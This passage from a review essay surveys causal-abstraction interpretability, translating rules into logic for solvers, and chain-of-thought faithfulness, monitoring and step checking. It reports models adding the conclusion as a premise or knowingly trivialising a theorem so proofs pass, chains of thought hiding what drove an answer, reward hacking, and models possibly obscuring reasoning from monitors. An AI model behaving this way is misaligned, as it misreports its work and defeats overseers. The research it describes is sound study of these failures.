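The test needs a map, called an alignment, that picks out the part of the state to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment. One unit rarely corresponds to one variable, so researchers usually use a map to transform the whole state into new coordinates, replace some of those coordinates, and transform the result back. They often train the map to maximize intervention accuracy, so accuracy can be high even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

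### The triviality result

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm for a task, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some state of each layer can produce any given output.
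- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a layer's state identifies the input exactly, so a complex enough map can calculate whatever value the algorithm would give its variable. Under the third, some state always leads to the algorithm's answer, and the map can switch to that state. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes its answers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez had the same worry about unrestricted maps between networks and theories.

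Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names and uses it to choose between Juana and Kristi. With a complex map, intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm.

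This is good evidence that a high intervention accuracy can be meaningless. Not every such result is meaningless, though, because the theorem only shows that a suitable map exists. When the researchers tested maps on names that weren't in the training data, accuracy was low, as we would expect if the maps had mostly memorised their examples.

### Which restrictions restore content

An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the state but can't calculate anything complicated. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But the maps sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and growing evidence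 suggests that some concepts aren't stored this way. Researchers may miss those concepts if they rule out complex maps, which may find things that aren't there.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear maps can also find things that aren't there. As a simplified example, suppose part of a network's state consists of two numbers, c and t. The first, c, is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second, t, is normally 0, and adding any amount to it adds the same amount to the answer. A linear map can replace t with s = t + 10c and leave c unchanged.

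For 27 + 64, c = 1 and t = 0, so s = t + 10c = 10. For 18 + 11, c and t are both 0, so s = 0. If a researcher copies s = 0 into the first calculation and transforms the state back, t = s − 10c = −10. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts, although the network never used c. The map has connected c, which records the carry, to t, which is unrelated to the carry but changes the answer. With 7c in place of 10c, the same change to s would have lowered the answer by 7.

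Something similar seems to happen in real models. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time. Pure rotations couldn't find a carry variable in it, but a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment could. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that this map had found:

| Change to the model | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
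| Removing the supposed carry dimensions | 98.8% |
| Removing two random dimensions | 99.12%, on average |

If the model had relied on those dimensions to carry, removing them should have ruined most additions that involve a carry. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model didn't rely on them. The model may also store a real carry variable in a more complicated way. In a deliberately absurd test on another model, the same kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the next verb was singular or plural.

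Choosing the map in advance is a stricter solution. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) builds a smaller version of a network by keeping some of its units, and the map reads off their values. Because the map isn't trained, nobody can fit it to the desired answer. But the resulting variables may not correspond to anything a person has a word for.

### Meanings assigned after training

Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant believes that one direction in the controller's internal state means "valve 3 is closed". The experiments suggest several ways to check this. She should keep the map from internal state to meaning simple and test it on situations she didn't use to choose it. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights. Changing the state along that direction should change the controller's decisions as expected, and removing that direction should make decisions about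 the valve worse.

If the direction passes, she has good reason to give it a truth condition. So the premise that learned representations have no semantics is too strong if it means nobody can ever supply one. But the published tests mostly concern one or two variables in narrow tasks, such as the order of two names, and nobody has come close to interpreting everything a large language model represents.

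The meaning would also have an error rate, which the engineer would have to estimate by testing. "Valve 3 is closed" could then be evidence in a probabilistic program, like the blips on the radar screen, but it shouldn't be used as a certain premise in a proof.

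## Whether natural language can be translated into logic accurately

A system that works from text has an advantage over one that works from camera images, because people already share the meanings of most words. But the words still have to be translated into formulas before a solver can use them. A solver is automated reasoning software that looks for an interpretation in which a set of formulas is true, or shows that none exists. Language models now do this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation, and the solver's guarantees depend on how accurate the formulas are.

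### From a question to a solver's answer

Suppose a company's rule is that staff who work nights get a bonus, and Ana, who works nights, asks a chatbot if she gets one. A typical system would:

1. Have a language model translate the rule and the facts about Ana into formulas.
2. Have it translate the question into the formula "Ana gets a bonus".
3. Give the solver the rule, the facts and "Ana doesn't get a bonus". If they can't all be true, she gets one.
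4. Turn the result back into English.

Three systems from 2023 established this design. In SatLM, the language model wrote a problem's constraints and a solver worked out the answer. Logic-LM sent the solver's error messages back to the model so that it could correct its formulas, and LINC generated several translations and took a majority vote. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and cites several studies in which such systems beat language models working alone on multi-step logic problems.

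### One rule with two meanings

Now suppose the rule is "Staff who work weekends or nights and hold a permit get a bonus". Either everyone needs a permit, or only the night workers do:

| Employee | If everyone needs a permit | If only night workers need one |
|---|---|---|
| Weekends, with a permit | Bonus | Bonus |
| Weekends, no permit | Bonus doesn't follow | Bonus |
| Nights, with a permit | Bonus | Bonus |
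| Nights, no permit | Bonus doesn't follow | Bonus doesn't follow |

The solver is sound on both readings. If the company meant the first but the language model used the second, the solver will produce a valid proof that the company owes a bonus to a weekend worker without a permit. The error is entirely in the translation, so rechecking the proof can't reveal it.

The table has "doesn't follow" instead of "no bonus" because the sentence states who gets a bonus without saying that nobody else does. A chatbot that tells a night worker without a permit that he isn't entitled to a bonus has added the premise that only the people described in the sentence get one. The company probably intended that premise, but a literal translation would leave it out.

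*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker that certifies any formula equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. Both formulas for the bonus rule should pass, so someone at the company still has to decide which one the company meant.

### Kinds of translation error

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, classify the ways in which formulas can misrepresent a text. The table applies several of their categories, and a few related ones, to simple examples:

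| Error | What the text means | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | All staff need a permit for the bonus | Only night workers need one | Some staff get a bonus by mistake |
| Missing background fact | Ana works Saturdays, so she works weekends | Only that she works Saturdays | The solver can't derive her bonus |
| Invented predicate | Ana holds the permit that the rule mentions | "HasLicence", which the rule doesn't use | The solver can't derive her bonus |
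| Weaker statement | Every valve is closed | Some valve is closed | A plant with open valves passes the check |
| Invented premise | Nothing about Ana's permit | Ana holds a permit | Ana may get a bonus by mistake |

The second and third errors are less dangerous in this example because Ana will probably complain about them, while nobody is likely to complain about the others until something goes wrong.

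Missing background facts are especially common in law, where people leave a lot unsaid. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models often judged that a contract entailed a statement, but a solver found that it didn't because the formulas lacked an assumption linking the two. Some of those assumptions would seem obvious to any lawyer. But the translations also introduced assumptions with no basis in the contract, so it isn't safe to tell a model to fill in whatever seems obvious.

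A translation can also be correct but too crude for its purpose. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". A formula could treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or it could use the single property "passed some exam". Both can represent the sentence, but the second doesn't let the solver represent which exam a student passed. Whether a formula is faithful also depends on the intended meaning of its symbols, which most systems never record.

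### Ways to test a translation

If an expert has written a correct formula, a solver can check whether the model's formula is equivalent to it by searching for an interpretation in which one is true and the other is false. For the two readings of the bonus rule, the solver would find a weekend worker with no permit and no bonus.

Some researchers instead give partial credit for the share of interpretations in which two formulas agree. The bonus rule has four basic sentences (weekends, nights, permit and bonus), so it has 16 interpretations. The two readings agree in 14 of them, so the wrong reading would score 87.5% even though it changes who gets the bonus. Brunello and colleagues recommend scoring formulas only by logical equivalence, and giving the model the vocabulary in advance so that both formulas use the same symbols.

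Because formulas written by experts are expensive, many studies only check whether the solver's final answer is right. This check has the same weakness as training a neurosymbolic system on final answers, since a wrong formula may still give the right answer.

Back-translation needs no expert formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English without seeing the original, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. This check catches many careless mistakes. But if the first translation drops the permit from the bonus rule, the English version will be "Staff who work weekends or nights get a bonus", and the two formulas will match. The check could miss the scope error in the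 same way, although a manager who read the English version would probably notice the mistake.

Comparing several translations has a similar limit, because they may all share one misreading, particularly if they come from the same model.

### Error rates in recent studies

Two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, supply many of the reference formulas that researchers use to score translations. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked samples of both by hand and found that over 40% of the reference formulas were wrong. They corrected them and retested several language models. The best was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google:

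| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Examples checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong reference formulas | 42.5% | 42% |
| Ambiguous sentences | 17.8% | 51% |
| Gemma's accuracy, original references | 50.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma's accuracy, corrected references | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| The same, unambiguous sentences only | 82.7% | 93.9% |

The reviewers found no errors in 213 formulas from a logic textbook's exercises, so they weren't simply too strict. Language models therefore translate better than older scores suggest, and published error rates that rely on the original references are probably too high. Brunello and colleagues conclude from other tests that frontier reasoning models do well when given the vocabulary in advance, as Gemma was here. Choosing a vocabulary is a separate task, and nobody seems to have a good way to score it.

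Even a low error rate is a problem for a long document. If a model gets 6.1% of sentences wrong, as Gemma did in the last row for MALLS, and the mistakes are independent, a fifty-sentence policy has only a 4% chance of containing no mistakes (0.939^50). With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 61%.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested back-translation on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repair, the two formulas were equivalent for between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and subject. The best repair method raised this to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. The rules that still failed often had nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions whose meaning was reversed in translation, or numerical limits that depended on something else.

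These figures aren't accuracy rates, because the mistake may have occurred in the translation back. One of the researchers, who read 25 of the original formulas without knowing which had passed, judged 13 of the 14 that passed to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that failed, and found only minor faults in the rest. But a separate language model that compared the English versions flagged a substantial change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed. That model has known biases and the human sample was tiny, so the true accuracy rate is uncertain.

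### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a version of this pipeline since August 2025. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, a customer first uploads a document, such as its rules on staff bonuses. Language models then extract variables ("works nights", "holds a permit") and logical rules that connect them. The customer also receives a report that links each rule and variable to statements in the document and scores how well the rules cover it. Staff can then correct the rules and test them on sample questions before locking a version for use.

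When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into values for these variables, and the software checks those values against the rules. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, a paper by AWS and its academic partners about the service, describes making several redundant translations. If confidence in the translation falls below a threshold the customer sets, the service marks the result as ambiguous. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block a bad answer.

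A "valid" result applies only to the details that the policy's variables represent. In AWS's example, a student claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might return "valid" if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is fake.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), makes a broader claim. The difference matters to buyers because accuracy at detecting correct responses doesn't measure how often the check accepts wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the check accepts 891 of the correct ones and 50 of the wrong ones. It has detected 99% of the correct answers,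 but about 5% of the answers it accepted are wrong. "Up to" also suggests a best case, and a customer with a messier policy may get worse results. The figure is Amazon's own, and no independent test of it seems to be public.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool, added in June 2026, that works out what changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. This should save a lot of work, but if a test has the wrong expected answer, the tool could make a correct rule wrong.

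### ATA and the separation of rules from cases

Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, studied a similar design for insurance claims. Their system translates the insurer's terms and conditions into logic once, so that experts can correct the formulas before use. Each new claim then needs only a much simpler translation. A small language model lists the people and things in the claim and the relations between them, such as "Alice is Bob's sister", and a solver checks whether the rules entail coverage.

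They tested it on 600 claims under three policies of 20 to 50 pages each. The comparison is with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ATA also used to translate the claims:

| | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with reasoning | 65.9% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| ATA, with no human corrections | 72.9% | 74.0% | 88.6% |

These results are roughly even, but accuracy rose sharply, to 87.2%, when the researchers compared the formulas with the travel policy and corrected them. Adding missing clauses, adding missing predicates and clarifying vague ones each contributed 4.7 to 4.8 percentage points. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.5% alone, and GPT-5 scored 68.8%.

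That comparison favours ATA, because nobody put similar effort into helping the other models. The researchers made the corrections themselves, though without looking at the test claims. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can find translation errors worth fixing. Correcting one rule also seems less likely than changing a long prompt to disturb the other rules.

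ATA gave the same answer every time it processed the same claim, but it still got about one travel claim in eight wrong after the corrections. The system rejects any claim that it can't prove is covered, so if the translation omits a clause that grants coverage, or a fact that the customer mentioned, the customer loses money and the solver reports no error.

Peer and Stabinger describe ATA as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it reads. They acknowledge that an attacker might still change the facts that reach the solver. Changing those facts could be enough to commit insurance fraud.

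### Proofs of the wrong statement

In mathematics, a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Erdős problem 124 became a well-known example in late 2025, when the theorem prover Aristotle proved a version of it in Lean. The problem concerns sets of whole-number bases for which the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). For these three bases, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7.

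Aristotle's version counts 1 as a power of each base, since any base to the power 0 is 1. These extra 1s help fill the gaps between sums and make the problem much easier. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and his co-authors asked about a harder version that excludes the smallest powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. Aristotle's proof doesn't settle that version, but early reports presented it as the solution to a problem that had been open for almost thirty years. Erdős's later wording was ambiguous, so the software may have proved the statement as he wrote it, even if he meant the harder version.

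Kim and colleagues looked for similar mismatches by having GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write formulas and proofs in Lean for 303 logic problems in English. They worried that the models would change the premises to make a proof succeed. They found little sign of this when a model wrote the formulas and proof in one pass; the model usually reported failure instead.

The results were worse when the model had to finalise its formulas before starting the proof. GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Software can catch this by comparing the premises before and after the proof stage. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it sometimes mistranslated the originals. In one problem, a premise stated that someone had won at a certain place, and the question was whether that person had won at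 a certain event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a win at the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted the proof, and a comparison of premises would have found no change.

### Whether people need to read only the statement

Supporters of checked outputs reasonably reply that people don't have to read the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, if they read the formal statement carefully. In mathematics this often works. For example, the statement of problem 124 is short, many people cared about it, and mathematicians soon noticed which version Aristotle had proved.

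But a short statement can depend on definitions elsewhere. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 5 − 9 = 0. Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant writes "the two pressure sensors agree" as a − b = 0, where a and b are natural numbers. The statement will be true when a is 5 bar and b is 9. Someone who reads only that line could easily miss the problem. A good precaution is to test the statement on a few cases where the answer is obvious, including some where it should be false.

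Careful readers also make mistakes. The two reviewers of FOLIO, both trained in logic, initially disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether a formula was correct. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to rules about who may use a computer system. On the hardest task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a precise summary in readable language. So the reply is much stronger if reviewers have good tools.

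Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to verify translations of long documents by hand at scale. The vocabulary for the Texas laws alone had close to 200 predicates. A language model can help choose which translations people should check. To bring the FOLIO dataset to 90% accuracy, an unguided reviewer would have to check over 76% of the examples, whereas Brunello and colleagues needed to check fewer than 20% by starting with those that a model flagged. Reviewing 20% of the examples can't by itself correct more than 20% of them, so their method relies on replacement formulas that the model writes, some of which will also be wrong.

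The reply is weakest for translations made during use. An insurer can have experts review its policy once, but having them review the formulas for every claim would remove most of the benefit of automation. It could ask the customer instead. Ana can't check a formula, but she can answer "You work weekends and don't hold a permit. Is that right?" That would catch many errors about the facts of her case, provided the English question matches the formula and Ana has no reason to lie.

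## Whether reasoning written in ordinary language is enough

If people can check a statement in English more easily than a formula, it may be simpler to leave the reasoning in English. Language models already write a chain of thought before they answer, with premises, steps and a conclusion that anyone can read. This looks like explicit reasoning without a formal semantics. Whether it is good enough depends on what the reader wants from it, because a chain of thought can go wrong in two ways.

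### Validity and faithfulness

A chain of thought is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. It is faithful if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

The AI controller at the chemical plant might order a shutdown and write that the pressure is 9 bar, the limit is 8, and the plant must shut down above the limit. This reasoning is valid, but it isn't faithful if the controller actually ordered the shutdown because it was the night shift, when most of the recorded faults happened. Another controller's reasoning would be faithful but invalid if it inferred a fault from an alarm, without allowing for false alarms, and reported that inference accurately.

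| System | Are the steps valid? | Did they produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a chain of thought | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Language model whose proof passes a checker | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Program that computes its answer from the recorded steps | Only if its rules are sound | Yes |

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method in which a language model translates a question into code and an interpreter runs the code to get the answer. This guarantees that the answer comes from the code, but the model may have had unstated reasons for writing that code. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

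If the pressure really is 9 bar, the plant should shut down regardless of the controller's actual reason, so valid reasoning is enough to justify this decision. Engineers need the reasoning to be faithful to predict later decisions, because a controller that was actually responding to the night shift might keep the plant running at 9 bar in the afternoon.

### What happens when researchers plant hints

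Researchers usually can't observe how a model reached its answer, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young, the cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In the same year Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after these changes. In those cases the answer can't have depended much on the written reasoning.

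In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to models built to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

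Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, count the hint as the cause.
4. Have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. Young also tried a second way of judging, which searched for telltale words and asked a panel of three language models about the remaining cases:

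| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, first judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question includes this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

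The professor's row shows how much these rates depend on the definition. The word search counts any chain that mentions what the professor believes, while the first judge looks for signs that the answer depended on it. Presumably many models mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for the same answer.

The 35.5% in the first row may be too low. That hint changed only about 11% of answers, and Young asked each question only once without a hint. Any added text can alter a model's output, so some of the changed answers might have changed regardless of what the hint said. In those cases, the model had no reliance on the hint to acknowledge.

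DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge used a broader definition. The difference is therefore poor evidence that models are becoming more faithful. Even with the higher score, the model failed to acknowledge the hints in about a quarter of the answers they influenced.

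People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough word search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without artificial hints planted in them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with an argument each time. If it answers yes both when asked whether pump A is older than pump B and when asked whether B is older than A, it probably settled on at least one answer before producing the argument for it. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

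### The case for monitoring anyway

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that chains of thought are useful even though they are incomplete. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends investing in monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in their training often write something like "Let's hack" first, and a monitor can catch this even if the written reasoning omits other influences on the model.

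Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, and for hard enough tasks they have to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes from lower layers to higher ones, and only a written word can carry a result back to the lower layers. If a network has 100 layers and each completes one step, a calculation with 1,000 successive steps must pass through written words at least nine times. A model that has learned from human writing will by default write those words in a way people can understand.

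This makes the hint experiments less damning. Copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The experiments mostly measure what models tend to write, and a model that often omits hints might still be unable to plan a complicated cyberattack without leaving traces in its reasoning. The argument seems right for harms that require long planning, but it offers little reassurance about a controller that opens the wrong valve, which may take only a step or two. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

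They also list several ways in which developers could lose this opportunity:

- Much more training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Rewarding the chain of thought for looking good could make it less faithful.
- Training final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights often produce both.
- New architectures could reason in numbers, without writing words.

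More advanced models might also learn to obscure their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive method, in which a language model scores the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what is needed to reach the answer). But if a model copied its answer from a hint and wrote a clear, complete argument for it, that argument could score well on both measures, so developers would need other tests too.

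Monitoring a model's written reasoning can contribute to a safety case, but it doesn't provide verifiable inference. The monitor is usually another language model, and it looks for suspicious reasoning without establishing that each step follows from the previous ones.

### Checking the written steps with logic

Several research groups try to establish validity by translating the written steps into logic one at a time. In an example from Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

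| Written step | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | Common sense: people's age is at most the current year minus their birth year |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | The source document, which covers all such children under 21 |
| Charlie qualifies | The earlier steps |

A language model translates each step into a formula, and a solver checks whether the step follows from what the system has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the text or in common sense, and the solver checks again. A step fails if it contradicts earlier steps, if the system can't find premises that support it, or if the system can't translate it.

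Feng and colleagues say that the system would report a contradiction if the second step were "at most 15". But under the formulas they give, that step is unsupported rather than contradictory, because an age of 10 is both at most 15 and at most 18. The formula for common sense is weaker than what people know, which is that someone born in 2005 turned 18 in 2023. Small gaps like this are easy to miss even in an example written to explain the method.

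The results below are for chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column follows from the published pass rates and overall accuracy:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed | Correct answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass is very informative for the puzzles, but in biomedicine it hardly changes how much a reader should trust the answer. The system also rejects three out of four biomedical chains, and most of the rejected chains lead to correct answers. Newer models can probably translate more of the steps. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in translation or in the added premises remain possible, so a pass can't guarantee that the English reasoning is correct.

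Mathematics is better suited to formal translation. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) translated steps of mathematical solutions into 30,809 Lean statements. An automatic prover proved 81.2% of them. The rest may be false, but they may also have been mistranslated, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Because these results are noisy, they trained a small neural network to turn the sequence of results into a score for the whole solution. Each proved statement has a proof that Lean accepts, but the score is only a prediction. *HERMES* (2025) catches translation errors by translating formal statements back into English and having a language model compare the result with the original.

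Those errors matter less if the system can correct a bad step before it affects later ones. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as the model writes it, and if its score is too low, the model tries again from that point. They tested this with seven models on eight sets of questions. On tax law, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Unverified steps, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
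|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.6% → 10.8% | 60.3% → 73.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37.7% → 20.2% | 59.9% → 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.7% → 17.5% | 59.9% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |

The method usually increased the share of verified steps, though not for Gemini 2.5 on these questions. Mistral's results show that better-supported steps don't always lead to better answers. Even after the improvement, at least one step in ten remained unverified, and a single bad step can invalidate a conclusion.

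*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding design. Software checks the calculations and explicit constraints, while a language model judges the deductions that are hard to formalise. A separate step extracts the premises from the question before the translator sees the reasoning, so the translator can't adjust them to excuse a mistake. With a Qwen reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, or two more problems out of 30. Success in planning a robot's route rose from 60.3% to 89.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy on questions about family relationships rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a method in which the model reviews its own answer reached 70.3%. The formal structure therefore seems to help most where software can do the checking.

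*SymStep* (2026) checks every step without using a language model as judge, so its checks are repeatable. Its tests cover only 84 problems, mostly puzzles and arithmetic, where the facts and rules are already precise.

### When better arguments are less faithful

Feng and colleagues also asked the model to revise chains of thought that failed. On the logic puzzles, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On tax law, the pass rate rose by ten percentage points and accuracy by 1.4. Much of the revision must therefore have improved the arguments without making the answers more accurate. A lawyer who needs a sound argument can use the revised reasoning, but it doesn't show an investigator where the answer came from.

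The format of the reasoning can cause the same problem. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) claims to enforce faithful reasoning by having the model reason freely and then write a list of steps, each with a formula in Lean, the earlier steps it relies on and the rule it uses. The list makes the steps much easier to check, but the model may have settled on its answer during the free reasoning, before writing the list.

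Training could make the conflict worse. Feng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues train models on reasoning that passed their checks. Korbak and colleagues say that rewarding valid steps might make a chain of thought less faithful, though they also think such training could make models reason more safely. Nobody yet knows how large either effect is. Developers could compromise by rewarding only the formal list and leaving the free reasoning for a monitor to read. Because the same weights would produce both, they would still have to test whether the free reasoning remained informative.

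### Drexler's middle course

*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposes an alternative to both English and logic, called quasilinguistic neural representations. These keep the structure of language but replace words with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns, and grammar with graphs. For example, "valve 3 is closed because the pressure is low" might become a graph with nodes for the valve, its state and the pressure, and a link for the cause. The embedding for "low" could carry a finer shade of meaning than any English word.

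Drexler's longer report, *QNRs*, argues that ordinary vocabulary is a poor medium for neural networks because training can adjust an embedding gradually but not a word. He also wants machines to build large shared stores of such graphs, which they could search and extend. An engineer could then see that one claim supports another, or delete a false entry. Both are far harder when knowledge is spread across a network's weights.

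However, people monitoring the system can read an English word but not an embedding. The embeddings also have no truth conditions of their own, so they are open to Woods's old complaint about semantic networks, that a diagram can look clear while nobody has settled what its links mean. A reader of Drexler's post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* objected that his proposals don't mention drift. If further training changed what the embedding for "closed" stands for, every stored claim about closed valves would change meaning, although the graphs would look the same.

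Drexler expects these representations to support both formal and informal reasoning. Formal reasoning would need nodes with fixed meanings. Engineers could fix the meanings of some nodes, for example by tying "valve 3 is closed" to a sensor and retesting the connection after each update. A proof checker could then work with those nodes, but the rest of the graph would need the same kinds of evidence as a chain of thought.

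## What a proof about a model shows about the world

Fixing the meaning of "valve 3 is closed" doesn't tell a proof checker what happens when the valve closes. For that it needs a world model, a representation of how the environment behaves that predicts the effects of actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety guarantees should combine a world model with a specification and a verifier. A very small version for the chemical plant might be:

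- World model: each minute the plant keeps 90% of its pressure p, and the controller adds u bar, so the next pressure is 0.9p + u.
- Specification: the pressure never exceeds 8 bar.
- Verifier: if p is at most 8 and u is at most 0.8, the next pressure is at most 7.2 + 0.8 = 8. A plant that starts within the limit therefore stays within it.

This short proof covers every future minute and every controller that adds at most 0.8 bar, even a neural network that nobody understands. But if a vent clogs and the plant starts keeping 95% of its pressure each minute, a controller that adds 0.8 bar every minute will push the pressure towards 16 bar. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about how much pressure the plant keeps is no longer true.

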